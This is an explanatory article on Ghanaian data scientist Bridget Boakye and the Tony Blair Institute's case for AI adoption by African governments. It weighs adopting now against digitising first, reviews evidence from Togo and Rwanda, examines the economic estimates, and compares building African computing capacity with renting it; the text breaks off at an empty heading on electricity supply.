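# Bridget Boakye on AI adoption and governance in African states

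## Bridget Boakye's career and approach to AI in Africa

Bridget Boakye is a Ghanaian data scientist, entrepreneur and writer who has led work on AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, founded the London-based non-profit in 2016, and it now employs about 1,000 people. The institute publishes policy papers and also advises governments, sometimes on the policies its papers recommend. The Asian Development Bank, in *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, describes this advice as covering strategy, policy and delivery, with technology as a part of each.

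Boakye and the institute believe AI is among the largest economic opportunities open to African states, and that governments should lead in using it. Other researchers dispute how soon a state with patchy internet access and paper records should adopt AI, whether the computing should happen in Africa or abroad, and how African countries can gain a say in the rules richer countries are writing.

The institute advises African governments on AI as well as writing about it. In the Tony Blair Institute's *How a Pan-African Roadmap Can Unlock the Potential of AI* (2023), it reported that it was advising Senegal's government on AI and data policy and had helped Senegal become the first African member of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on responsible use of the technology. The same month, in African Business' *How to realise Africa’s $1.5 trillion AI opportunity* (2023), it described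 a toolkit it had built to help African governments find uses for AI and partners to work with. The work was continuing in July 2026, when Blair visited the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Addis Ababa to discuss AI in public services, according to allAfrica's *Tony Blair Backs Ai-Driven Public Service Reform* (2026). Because the institute advises governments on adopting AI, it has a stake in their doing so, whoever funds it, and its papers are best read with that in mind.

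### From teaching to AI policy

Boakye spent her early childhood in Ghana and moved to the United States at ten. She studied economics at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, concentrating on African development and history. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *AI Policy Between the UK and Africa with Bridget Boakye*, the fullest record of her views, she traces her interest in gender and economic development to Swarthmore, which she describes as known for its focus on social justice.

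Boakye first worked in education, business and media. According to *Bridget Boakye*, re:publica's speaker profile for a conference in Accra, she taught mathematics in New York and worked for the start-ups Shypmate, She Leads Africa and Babu Global. She also co-founded two companies: TalentsinAfrica, a recruitment platform, and ChaleKasa, a customer-review website. In October 2019 the Harambe Entrepreneur Alliance named TalentsinAfrica one of its top 20 companies. Much of her work in those years was business development, and she came to the technical side of AI later. She told The Good Robot that returning to Ghana to represent a technology company, in a mostly male field, forced her to think about what being an African woman meant in that setting.

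By late 2022 she was at the institute, and she introduced herself as its AI lead, with a background in data science, at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy (transcript in IGF, *Afro-feminist AI Governance*, 2022). Digital Watch's *Afro-feminist AI governance; challenges and lessons* (2022) dates the session to 30 November. The last dated confirmation of her post is in AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023), which on 3 April 2023 listed her as Artificial Intelligence Lead in the institute's Internet Policy Unit. Whether she still holds that post in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

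Part of Boakye's job concerned women in AI. The institute ran an African Women in AI initiative, which led to a summit. According to the session proposal IGF published, the institute was also due to help launch a framework for "Afro-feminist" AI governance, rules that start from the circumstances of African women. Pollicy, a feminist think tank in Uganda, was leading that project.

### What counts as technology, and what counts as good

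Boakye starts from a much wider definition of technology than the usual one. She takes it from Chakanetsa Mavhunga, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on African history and technology. Mavhunga argues that people who picture technology as something that comes out of laboratories and factories will overlook most of what Africans have built. Boakye concludes that the definition determines who counts as an innovator, and therefore whose ideas shape what comes next. She considers good technology to be whatever lets people live and operate within their own social and cultural contexts.

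Her example is the true story behind the film *The Boy Who Harnessed the Wind*, in which a Malawian boy builds a windmill from scrap to pump water to his family's cornfields during a drought. She sees the same thing in Accra, where people turn waste into something useful. She concludes that good technology comes from giving people the knowledge, resources and money to build what they need.

Boakye first asks what people are trying to do, rather than the usual question about Africa and AI, which is how far behind the continent is. The windmill is an imperfect guide to AI because its builder understood every part and could repair it. A health ministry that buys a diagnostic model from a foreign company usually can't do either, and Boakye discusses that kind of dependence later in the interview.

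The wide definition is also why she avoids the phrase "AI ethics" with policymakers. She values the academic field, but finds that the term "lacks meaning" for officials, who have to work out what it requires them to do. Many young Africans also see it as a Western subject to which they have nothing to add. She prefers "responsible innovation", by which she means solving a problem creatively, in a way that lasts and suits the place.

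Boakye uses the phrase to point to a history her listeners already know. Wangari Maathai, the Kenyan founder of the Green Belt Movement and the first African woman to win a Nobel Prize, is famous as an activist, but Boakye presents her as an innovator. In the 1970s, Maathai combined environmental restoration with community development and training so that local people had reasons to support the work. Boakye's second example is a woman in 1920s Botswana who used a tribal levy to fund a public health system, decades before Britain had the National Health Service. Boakye also names living researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, both known for work on bias in AI systems, but she thinks the older stories do more to persuade young Africans that the subject belongs to them.

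The change of vocabulary can obscure the need to protect people. Maathai's communities took part in the work and could see its results, but much of AI ethics deals with people who never chose the system that judges them and may not know it exists. "Innovation" is an odd word for protecting them. Boakye's definition does so through its requirement that a solution suit its context. At the 2022 forum, Kristophina Shilongo, a Namibian researcher at Research ICT Africa, showed how much this can require, using the example of chatbots meant to help victims of domestic violence. In Southern Africa, Shilongo said, many of these women share a phone with their abuser, so a chatbot that works well elsewhere could put them in more danger.

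### Cautious optimism

Boakye calls her position on adoption "cautious optimism". She is optimistic on economic grounds, describing AI as probably one of the biggest opportunities available to countries and their leaders and citing a United Nations estimate of $1.5 trillion for Africa by 2030. She says developing states cannot ignore it. She sees the most promise in health care, agriculture and public services, where her example is Togo's use of satellite images to direct cash aid during the pandemic. She also has hopes for translation, because Africans speak more than 2,000 languages and software that handled them well would open the internet and government services to many more people. Her caution does not make her hostile to foreign technology companies, and she praises Google's work with Mali to digitise the Timbuktu manuscripts.

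Boakye warns against overstating the benefits of AI. She argues that Africa's problems are so large and tangled that people are tempted to say AI will fix them all. She also does not expect the benefits to spread evenly unless governments act to spread them. An adviser therefore has to match what the technology can do at present to what the government wants to do for its citizens, and consider whether the country has the digital infrastructure and other resources to make the system work. Her example of a bad match is emotion-recognition software, which is supposed to detect people's feelings from signs such as facial expressions. She says the institute does not want to persuade governments to adopt a product like that when it has little to do with what they need to deliver.

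The exercise is a sensible guard against hype and more definite than most statements of principle, but it is weaker against misuse. A government that wants to watch its opponents may find that facial recognition matches its goals very well, and only the words "for its citizens" would rule out that use. A ministry with good intentions could also check the technology, the goal and the infrastructure, find all of them in order, and still overlook a risk. Boakye lists wildlife conservation among the promising uses of data systems in Africa, but Shilongo told the 2022 forum that tools for tracking animals in Southern Africa can also unintentionally track the San communities who move with the herds.

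### Three obstacles

The first obstacle Boakye identifies is algorithmic colonisation, a term she takes from the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. In Birhane's account, African countries import algorithms that fit local problems badly. These imports crowd out local products and make the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. Boakye insists that this is more than theory, citing reporting from MIT on tests of foreign-made facial-recognition tools in places such as South Africa. Rachel Adams similarly found in *AI in Africa* (May 2022) that foreign AI dominates in the region and may not be compatible with local development priorities.

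The charge has two parts, bad fit and crowding out, which call for different remedies. Bad fit is a technical fault that a foreign supplier could in principle correct with local data and testing. Crowding out would remain, and might get worse, because a well-adapted import leaves less room for a domestic rival. Boakye advises governments to refuse products that are harmful or do not deliver what the seller promised, and to leave space for local developers. This addresses bad fit directly, but she does not say how a ministry should weigh a better foreign product today against a local industry later.

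Her second obstacle is unequal internet access. People who are offline leave few digital records, so AI systems trained on such records learn least about them and perform worst when a government uses the systems to serve them. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* puts internet penetration at 38% in Africa, against 68% worldwide. Boakye adds that averages hide divides between men and women and between urban and rural areas. She also cites a speaker from the digital-rights group Access Now, who said at the institute's summit that a government that shuts down the internet removes its people from the data as well as from the conversation.

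At the 2022 forum, Yolanda Lannquist of The Future Society, a non-profit that has worked on several African AI strategies, said that capable computer-science graduates in African countries build on models that Western developers trained on Western data. They do so because there is too little local text and too few local images to do otherwise. Bobina Zulfa of Pollicy said that the models then under development included barely any African languages. Connecting more people to the internet would therefore only partly help, since people who find nothing online in their own language will not add much local data.

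The third obstacle is the lack of data protection and privacy law. Boakye sees such law as supporting the second remedy, which calls for more data, even though it restricts how data can be used. People who expect a company or ministry to misuse their information hold back, and the field develops more slowly. She therefore calls data protection essential regulatory infrastructure that a country needs before it can adopt AI responsibly.

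She says about half of African countries had such laws as of 2020, but that figure is now six years old and is no guide to today's total. Since then, the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cyber security and personal data, has come into force, as the institute noted in 2023. A current count of laws would also not show how comprehensive or consistent they are. The abstract of researcher Chinasa Okolo's April 2025 MIT LIDS talk, *Broadening Perspectives on African Governance in the Era of AI*, described existing efforts as fragmented and still called for comprehensive and harmonised data regulation across the continent.

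### Boakye's words and the institute's

Boakye speaks under her own name in the interview and the forum transcript, but most of the written case for AI in Africa comes from the institute. That includes *Reaping the Rewards of the Next Technological Revolution*, its 2022 report on how African countries can adopt AI faster. The Good Robot includes the report in the interview's reading list without naming its authors. It is probably the "upcoming report" that Boakye mentions in the interview, just after listing the uses of AI she finds most promising. If so, the interview was recorded in 2022 or earlier, before the current wave of generative AI had reached most governments. Her part in writing the report is unconfirmed, so the interview is a safer guide to her views.

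Later publications are less directly connected to Boakye. The pan-African roadmap and the *African Business* column of September 2023 both use "we" to mean the institute. African Business' *Why Africa's leaders need to prioritise AI* (2024) makes a similar case, but nothing in it ties the argument to Boakye or the institute. The longest recent statement, Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025), lists Rishon Chimboza and Nzioka Waita as contributors. A column promoting it, African Business' *Africa's AI moment* (2025), is also written on behalf of the institute.

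The institute's tone grew more urgent than Boakye's between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it wrote that AI was "in no way the panacea" for Africa's problems, which is close to Boakye's own caution. By April 2025 it was calling AI the "single greatest opportunity" to speed up development, where Boakye had said "probably one of the biggest", and in a column it told African leaders that the world was not waiting and neither should they. Boakye sets no such deadline in the interview. She would match what a government adopts to the infrastructure it already has, which could mean that some states adopt little at first.

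## Whether African governments should adopt AI now or build the foundations first

The Tony Blair Institute wants African governments to adopt AI quickly because it thinks the technology can repair weaknesses in the state itself. In its April 2025 paper, the institute attributes the failures of African public services to three barriers. Governments have too little money and too few skilled staff, know too little about the people they serve, and divide their work among ministries that rarely cooperate. The institute calls this a "doom loop" because each weakness makes the others worse.

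Farming is one of the institute's examples. Some countries have one agricultural adviser for every 10,000 farmers. Many have not held an agricultural census for more than a decade, so officials struggle to direct subsidies to the right people. Several ministries may also share control of water. The institute proposes a remedy for each problem. An app that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph would help a few advisers serve more farmers, satellite images would supply some of the missing data, and a shared data hub would give every ministry the same facts.

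Malawi has tried something close to this. The institute's staff helped the government merge its farm data into one registry and built a mobile app to verify almost 3 million farmers' records. They then developed a machine-learning model that sorted farmers by productivity and land, and the government used it to help allocate subsidies. The institute reports that this made the programme more efficient but gives no figure for the gain. Because the registry and app came before the model, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from AI.

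The institute's general plan is for governments to adopt AI quickly in health, education, agriculture and administration while building the connectivity, rules and skills that larger systems need. It argues that early successes build momentum, and that delay slows growth and increases reliance on foreign products.

Much of the second track is digital public infrastructure, the shared state systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public services run on. Rwanda, for example, has linked its classification of households by income to its online services platform, so that the state can automatically enrol poorer families in subsidised health insurance. In its April 2025 column for African Business, the institute compared AI without such systems to "building skyscrapers on sand", but it also wanted governments to design the systems for AI from the start. A ministry that ignores AI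 when it chooses its data formats may have to rebuild later, which is a good reason to run the two tracks together. But this only shows that governments should plan for AI early, which they could do without buying any.

To pay for the plan, the institute proposes an AI-Financing Compact between governments, lenders and companies. Lenders would offer cheap loans and debt relief to governments that adopt AI, private firms would share the cost of infrastructure, and scorecards would track each country's readiness. The link to debt relief is the most doubtful part. The institute would make "AI-driven governance" a core criterion, which would give an indebted government a reason to buy AI whether or not it could use it. The institute cites as a precedent Ghana.GOV, a platform for taxes, business registration and other services, for which Ghana raised $200 million from the World Bank and private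 investors. In a safer version of the compact, lenders could reward that kind of digitisation and leave AI optional.

### The case for waiting

In a piece Brookings published in February 2026, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister of digital economy, argues that African countries should "digitize before automating". He begins with a small Gabonese hospital where nurses keep the patient register by hand and sometimes lose whole patient histories. He calls adopting AI in such conditions "premature automation". He compares it to importing factories before a country has the skilled workers, suppliers and customers to sustain them, as he says Ghana did in the 1950s and 1960s. Ghana's new industries depended on imported inputs, had few links to the rest of the economy, and eventually faltered. Doumba fears that AI would repeat the pattern, with African countries exporting raw data and importing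 finished algorithms.

Doumba and the institute partly agree. Doumba wants governments to test AI in pilots and sandboxes, which are controlled trials under a regulator's supervision. The institute also wants sandboxes, and accepts that some countries "must first invest in digital infrastructure and reliable connectivity". They disagree about what a very poor state should do by default. The institute believes small "quick wins" are available to any government, while Doumba would digitise the records first.

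The institute says that governments will have to navigate trade-offs, but its dual-track plan includes no test for when a country is unready and no guidance on which track to cut if the money covers only one. Both tracks also need engineers and data managers, and the shortage of these workers is part of the first barrier the institute identifies.

Doumba's position also has a gap, because digitising first does not guarantee independence. His article praises the data ecosystem that Kenya built on M-Pesa mobile payments and digital IDs. But in the Brookings podcast *Foresight Africa at the 2026 Spring Meetings* (2026), he complained that foreign multinationals own Africa's mobile-money networks and that AI would add another layer to a system Africans already don't own. A country could follow his sequence and still end up dependent unless it settled who owned the foundations. He also does not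 say how much digitisation a country needs before it adopts AI. The economist Richard Sebaggala (2026), in *Sequencing or Stagnation*, called the article thoughtful, but his title points to the risk that countries will stagnate while they wait.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) has made both arguments at once. One of its senior officials told policymakers in Morocco to move swiftly on AI, according to *UNECA Warns Africa Risks Remaining Uncompetitive, Urges AI Adoption* (Bafana, 2026). The commission also warned finance ministers there that weak data and energy infrastructure could shut the continent out of AI's benefits, according to allAfrica's *Africa Risks Missing AI Revolution As UN Urges Borrowing*.

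Chinasa Okolo's *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025) objects to treating AI as the starting point. She wrote it after attending the Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted the same month the institute published its paper. A document handed out there, at a session sponsored by Google and others, claimed that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. Okolo calls this technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve society's problems, and points out that technology companies profit from it because African governments are probably their largest potential market on the continent. She does not oppose AI. She thinks the electricity, internet access and education it requires would be worth having even if the AI boom ended.

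The institute is more careful than the document Okolo criticises. It calls AI a "force multiplier" for other spending and warns against diverting money from essential services. But its account of hunger supports her case. Only 4% of Africa's agricultural land is irrigated, compared with 42% in South Asia. Harvests rot for lack of storage, and in some areas local transport makes up half the final price of food. AI might help a government choose where to put a canal or a road, but someone would still have to build it. Yet most of the remedies the institute proposes for hunger are tools for collecting, sharing or analysing data.

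### Togo: AI in place of a missing registry

Novissi, Togo's emergency cash programme, is the best-documented test of whether AI can make up for a missing foundation. In a September 2023 column for African Business, the institute presented it to African leaders as an AI success to learn from. But the programme's first and largest phase, which began in April 2020, used no machine learning. It paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital who had registered by phone and were listed in the voter register with an informal occupation.

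Later that year, the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended the payments to rural areas and used machine learning to choose the recipients. They had enough money for only 29% of people in the eligible places, and Togo had no registry of household incomes to show who was poorest. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they designed in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of mobile subscribers and trained a model to predict poverty from records of phone use, so that the government could pay the subscribers predicted to be poorest.

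The researchers judged the method mainly by its exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% whom it wrongly ruled ineligible. In the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units, the phone model missed 53% of these people. That was better than the available alternatives, which selected people by where they lived and would have missed 61% or 67%, depending on the size of the area used.

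A full registry would probably have done better. In the researchers' simulation of a nationwide programme, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest. Selecting people by household assets missed 46%, and a perfectly calibrated poverty score missed 37%, although such scores become less accurate as they age. A simple rule that gave all the money to agricultural workers missed 48%. Across both settings, the model's exclusion errors were 4–21% lower than those of geographic targeting and 9–35% higher than those of the registry methods, in relative terms rather than percentage points.

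The model also needed fresh data. Aiken and colleagues found that precision fell by 10–14% when the phone records or the model were about 18 months old, a loss nearly as large as the whole gain over geographic targeting. A government that wanted to keep using the model would have to keep paying for surveys.

Many people dropped out before the model could assess them. Applicants needed a voter card, a SIM card and enough literacy to register through a phone menu. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of all those who tried failed. Among people the model could score, it was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But in rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, according to a 2018–2019 survey.

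Novissi shows that a state can use AI before all its foundations are in place, especially in an emergency. But Togo did have some foundations, so the program is not evidence that a state can do without them entirely. It had a voter register updated months earlier, a working mobile-money network and a national statistics office able to run large surveys, whereas the hospital in Doumba's example has only a paper ledger.

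### Rwanda: digitisation without AI

Rwanda's Irembo platform offers more than 100 government services online, including civil registration and land services. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Irembo cut processing times by 80% and saves citizens 40 million working hours a year, all without AI. The institute cites only Irembo's own website, so the figures need independent checking. If they are even roughly right, Irembo is the strongest evidence in the institute's paper for Doumba's position, because ordinary digitisation produced a larger and more certain gain than those reported for most AI pilots.

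Using Irembo as its example, the institute suggests that AI could next help detect welfare fraud, predict demand and guide people to services they have not asked for. Rwanda is well placed to try this because it digitised first and has the records such systems need. Its experience is therefore a poor guide for countries that have not digitised.

### Skills and jobs

The institute and Doumba both note that nearly 12 million young people enter the labour market each year, but employers create only about 3 million formal jobs. The institute concludes from this that governments need AI to close the gap, while Doumba concludes that AI could widen it.

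The institute's advice on skills has broadened since 2023. In its column for African Business that year, it noted that African countries ranked lowest for technology and data-science skills in a report by the online-course company Coursera. It urged leaders to form training partnerships like the US-India AI Initiative, with scholarships, workshops for officials and knowledge transfer from companies. It also wanted more pilot projects, citing Zipline's medical drone deliveries in Ghana and Rwanda, and suggested governments study Singapore's arrangement with Google Cloud for testing generative AI.

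By 2025 the institute wanted AI teaching at every level of education, with particular attention to small language models. These need much less computing power than the largest systems and can run on a phone or laptop, even with a poor connection. A ministry could use one to summarise documents or answer citizens' questions. Okolo, one of the institute's sharper critics, also prefers small models for places with few resources.

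Basic schooling is a harder problem. The institute reports that only 10% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can read and understand a simple text. It hopes AI tutors will help, and cites a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which students who used chatbots outperformed their peers. The institute acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the gains lasted.

Its other proposals for young people mostly concern matching them to work. Harambee, a South African platform, uses AI to assess job seekers' skills and suggest work they can travel to. By its own count, it has opened up 1.2 million job opportunities. Better matching can fill vacancies faster, but it cannot raise the number of jobs from 3 million to 12 million. The institute blames the shortage on costly credit, unreliable energy and weak economic policy, which AI does little to fix.

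Doumba warns about the loss of jobs that already exist, such as those in Kenyan and Rwandan call centres, South African logistics and Nigerian back offices. The institute mentions displacement only as a fear that makes civil servants resist new tools. However, Doumba's remedy would give limited protection, because a foreign company that sends its customer calls to Nairobi can automate them regardless of what the Kenyan government decides about AI in its own ministries.

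The available job forecasts do not settle the question. The African Development Bank's *Africa’s AI Productivity Gain* (2025) projects 35–40 million net new jobs by 2035 if everything goes well. Genesis Analytics' March 2024 summary of the African AI market suggests about 500,000 jobs a year, roughly one for every 18 young people now left without a formal job. Telecoms Chamber's *AI to Contribute $1.5 Trillion to Africa’s Economy by 2030* reports that the software company SAP projects 230 million new digital jobs by 2030. That is about as many jobs as there will be new workers over 19 years, so it cannot be a realistic count of additional jobs.

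Data on current use are firmer. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) cites a Microsoft finding that 14.1% of working-age people in the Global South used AI tools in late 2025, against 24.7% in the Global North. Across 15 African countries, only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 had basic computer skills. Brookings adds that researchers have paid little attention to informal workers, who by its figures make up about 83% of Africa's workforce. These data suggest that most young Africans are not yet equipped to compete for jobs that AI creates, but they do not show whether AI has so far created or destroyed jobs in Africa.

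### Where the $1.5 trillion comes from

The $1.5 trillion estimate that Boakye and the institute both cite goes back at least to a February 2021 speech by Vera Songwe, then head of UNECA. The commission's *UN forum unveils the wonders of artificial intelligence and other STIs* (2021) reports her saying that Africa could expand its economy by that amount by "capturing just 10%" of a global AI market that would reach $15.7 trillion in 2030. The estimate is 10% of $15.7 trillion, rounded down, and Songwe offered no evidence in the speech that Africa was likely to capture that share.

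The global figure comes from *Sizing the prize*, in which PwC estimated how much larger the world's GDP could be in 2030 because of AI. The estimate includes gains to firms and consumers that never buy an AI product, so it is not a measure of market size. PwC attributed $1.2 trillion of the total, or 5.6% of GDP, to a region that combines Africa, Oceania and the Asian markets outside China and developed Asia. The UN's figure for Africa alone is therefore larger than PwC's figure for that whole region.

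Later publications misreport these figures. UNECA has since credited the $1.5 trillion to PwC. Elsewhere, UNECA assigns the whole $1.2 trillion to Africa, although that estimate covers a larger group. Brookings does the same and puts the amount at about 6% of African GDP, which would require an African economy of about $20 trillion in 2030. The African Development Bank expects one of $4.23 trillion in 2035, before any gain from AI.

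Newer estimates differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| UNECA | $1.5 trillion by 2030 | A tenth of PwC's global total |
| PwC | $1.2 trillion in 2030 | Extra GDP for Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets |
| Genesis Analytics | $2.9 trillion by 2030 | Value added to the African economy |
| African Development Bank | $1 trillion by 2035 | Extra GDP if Africa captures 4% of the global gain |
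| McKinsey | $61–103 billion | Value of generative AI used at scale |
| Google | Up to $30 billion by 2030 | Contribution to sub-Saharan Africa's economy |

The largest estimate, that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by the end of the decade, is among the least convincing. Genesis Analytics says AI is already worth $16.5 trillion a year worldwide, which is more than PwC forecast for 2030, even though it lists PwC's study among its sources. The mobile industry association GSMA repeated the $2.9 trillion estimate, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI could boost Africa’s economy by $2.9tn by decade’s end*, but did not independently confirm it.

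The low estimates are narrower in scope. McKinsey's *Africa's gen AI potential* covers only generative AI, which produces text and images, while the firm's *Leading, not lagging* attributes at least 60% of AI's total value to older methods. Google's $30 billion estimate, reported by ITWeb, leaves out North Africa. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the $1.5 trillion that a Google director quoted at a Nigerian summit in 2024, according to Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024). IT-Online reports that PwC's newer study puts the boost to African output at no more than 4.9 percentage points over a decade, and lower if trust and cooperation are weak.

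The African Development Bank's estimate is the most useful for deciding when to adopt because it specifies the conditions for growth. The bank projects that Africa would gain $1 trillion only if data, computing, skills, trust and capital all improved together. It scores the continent's present readiness at 32 out of 100, against 68 for the G20 countries it used for comparison. If current habits continue, it expects a gain of about $250 billion, with pilot projects multiplying but never growing into national services. On these figures, three quarters of the possible gain depends on the slower of the institute's two tracks.

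## Whether to build computing capacity in Africa or rent it from abroad

Computing is one of five things that the African Development Bank says must improve before Africa can gain $1 trillion from AI. The Tony Blair Institute calls it "compute", meaning the capacity to store, process and transfer data at scale. The term covers chips, servers, data centres and the software that runs them. A country can build this capacity or rent time on machines elsewhere through a cloud service. The institute recommends both, with a different emphasis in each publication.

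### How much capacity Africa has

*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) counts about 256 data centres in Africa, fewer than half as many as in the United Kingdom. South Africa has 64, Nigeria 28, Kenya 19, Morocco 14 and Egypt 13. Rwanda has three, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026).

These counts give a small site the same weight as a huge one, so electricity use is a better measure. allAfrica cites a 2025 industry estimate that East Africa's working data centres draw 30 megawatts in total. Boyd Chislett, an executive at the African data-centre company Cassava Technologies, says that 40,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, need over 100 megawatts (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). At that rate, East Africa's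 30 megawatts would power about 12,000 GPUs if the data centres did nothing else. By comparison, Microsoft ordered 462,000 advanced GPUs in 2024.

Cassava opened a site with 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town this year. It is already full, and the company is seeking up to $1 billion, mostly for more Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). In September, Cassava and Vodafone Egypt launched Egypt's first "AI factory", a data centre full of AI chips (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). A much larger 500-megawatt site is planned near Casablanca, according to *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026).

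Countries also differ in how easily they could run such sites or connect to foreign ones. Agbeyangi and Lukose report that 92% of Moroccans and 80% of South Africans use the internet, compared with 48% of Kenyans and 46% of Nigerians. Electricity grids are fairly stable in North Africa, South Africa and Kenya, but blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa.

The shortage affects individual researchers most. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of about 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for AI competitions. Only 5% had the computing power their projects needed. The others relied on Google's Colab service, which offers free use of older chips for a few hours a week. Zindi attracts many learners, so the share with enough computing power may be higher in established laboratories.

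### The institute's two studies

In *State of Compute Access* (2023), the Tony Blair Institute tried to measure the gap. It commissioned the research firm Omdia to audit 55 countries on 25 indicators in seven categories, covering skills and electricity as well as hardware. In 47% of the countries, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered no local parallel computing, which splits a task among many processors, as AI requires.

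The institute sorted some of the countries into groups. It placed Nigeria and South Africa among the "rising giants", alongside Brazil and India, because their stock of servers was growing quickly and the state had taken a central role. It classed Rwanda as "nascent", along with Poland and Greece, and Ghana and Ethiopia as "emerging", which the institute treats as an even earlier stage. It concluded that a supercomputer might bring a country short-term prestige, but a stable power supply would bring greater returns.

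Omdia and the Tony Blair Institute added 12 countries to *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024), including five in Africa: Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mozambique and Tunisia. They also dropped seven indicators and introduced four, including clean energy and demand for AI skills. A change in a country's results between the two editions may therefore partly reflect the new method.

The institute found that the number of servers in sub-Saharan Africa had grown by 25.8%, compared with a global average of 14.6%. But the region still had only about as many servers as Spain. It was also buying large numbers of cheaper machines, while countries such as Switzerland were replacing theirs with fewer, more powerful ones designed for AI. Counting servers therefore overstates Africa's progress. The main obstacle was still unreliable electricity, with sub-Saharan countries averaging 87 blackouts a year,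 compared with one in North America.

Neither edition names its authors or mentions Boakye in its acknowledgements, so there is no basis for attributing the findings or recommendations to her.

### Three ways to get more

The quickest option is to buy access to existing machines. In its September 2023 column for African Business, the institute urged African leaders to form partnerships with cloud and computing companies so that universities, start-ups and ministries could use the companies' machines immediately. It cited a scheme in which Nvidia, UNECA and others offered training and computing to the statistics offices of ten African countries, but thought the scheme too small. It still considered building capacity locally critical in the longer term.

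Renting is harder in Africa than the column suggests. Manouan and colleagues point out that cloud companies usually require an internationally accepted bank card, but only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Few of these companies accept mobile money, and they charge in dollars, so a fall in the Nigerian naira or the Ghanaian cedi raises the local price. Distance also slows the service. A signal from Africa typically takes 74 to 84 milliseconds to reach an Amazon or Microsoft cloud server and return, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. That delay hardly matters for training a model, but it can disrupt a spoken conversation with one. A government could solve the payment problem by buying access in bulk and distributing it to researchers.

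In its 2023 study, the institute proposed that neighbouring countries share facilities, as European states do through EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing programme. It also proposed a Compute Development Fund, through which governments, companies and philanthropists would subsidise access to AI servers and help countries pay for data centres. The fund would hold a reserve of GPUs as collateral for further investment.

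The case for sharing is strong because the demand documented so far is modest. Manouan and colleagues report that a coalition led by the United Nations Development Programme found demand for 7 million GPU-hours to train AI models in Africa. About 800 chips, less than half the number at Cassava's Cape Town site, could supply that by running constantly for a year. The estimate leaves out running models after training, and Cassava's site is full, which suggests that commercial demand is higher. Even so, few African countries could keep a large national facility busy with training alone.

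EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme, has 36 member countries and a budget of about €8 billion for 2021–2027. The main difficulty for a shared African facility is political. The Tony Blair Institute acknowledged in 2024 that many African countries heavily restrict the movement of data across borders, which would make a shared facility hard to use for health or tax records. The African Union's data-protection treaty took almost ten years to gain the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Governments could start with work that involves no personal data, such as training language models on public text.

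By April 2025, the Tony Blair Institute was putting more weight on national capacity. It told governments to build energy-efficient computing hubs, but to combine them with cloud services and regional centres. It also suggested agreements for private firms to lend their spare capacity to public projects. For places with poor connections, it recommended edge computing, which processes data on a phone or a nearby server. Edge computing fits well with the institute's support for small language models.

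### What owning and renting cost

Manouan and colleagues report that Cassava expects to spend about $720 million on up to 12,000 GPUs across several countries, or about $60,000 per GPU, including its share of the buildings and equipment. At that rate, a site with 2,000 GPUs would cost roughly $120 million. Based on Chislett's estimate of power needs, it would draw about 5 megawatts. At an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity would add about $13 million.

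The $133 million total would buy up to 52.6 million GPU-hours over the three years. The cost of each useful hour depends on how heavily the chips are used.

| Share of time the chips are in use | Owner's cost per GPU-hour used |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2.53 |
| 70% | $3.62 |
| 35% | $7.24 |
| 20% | $12.67 |

In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost an average of $7.32 an hour worldwide and $13.55 in Africa, according to allAfrica. Owning the chips would cost less per hour of use than renting at the world average price if they were busy more than about 35% of the time. But customers who commit to long contracts pay much less. Manouan and colleagues found prices starting at about $2.20 an hour in September 2025. Reserving 2,000 chips for three years at that price would cost about $116 million, slightly less than building the site would cost.

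The calculation leaves out staff, repairs and interest, which would make owning more expensive. It also assumes that the chips are worthless after three years, which overstates the cost of owning. Cassava has not disclosed which chips it will use, so the match with the H100 is approximate. Even so, the calculation shows that a half-empty national data centre could easily cost more than renting, while a busy one might not.

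Small teams have a clearer reason to rent. Manouan and colleagues priced a server with eight H100 chips for a team of four researchers. Buying and running it for three years would cost $800,000 to $1 million, much of it for a specialist to maintain the server. Renting would cost $103,000 to $600,000 a year, depending on the supplier. Over three years, the cheapest rental would cost less than half as much as buying, but the most expensive would cost far more. A large site spreads the specialist's salary over thousands of chips, so the best choice for a university may differ from the best choice for a country.

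### Who supplies the electricity

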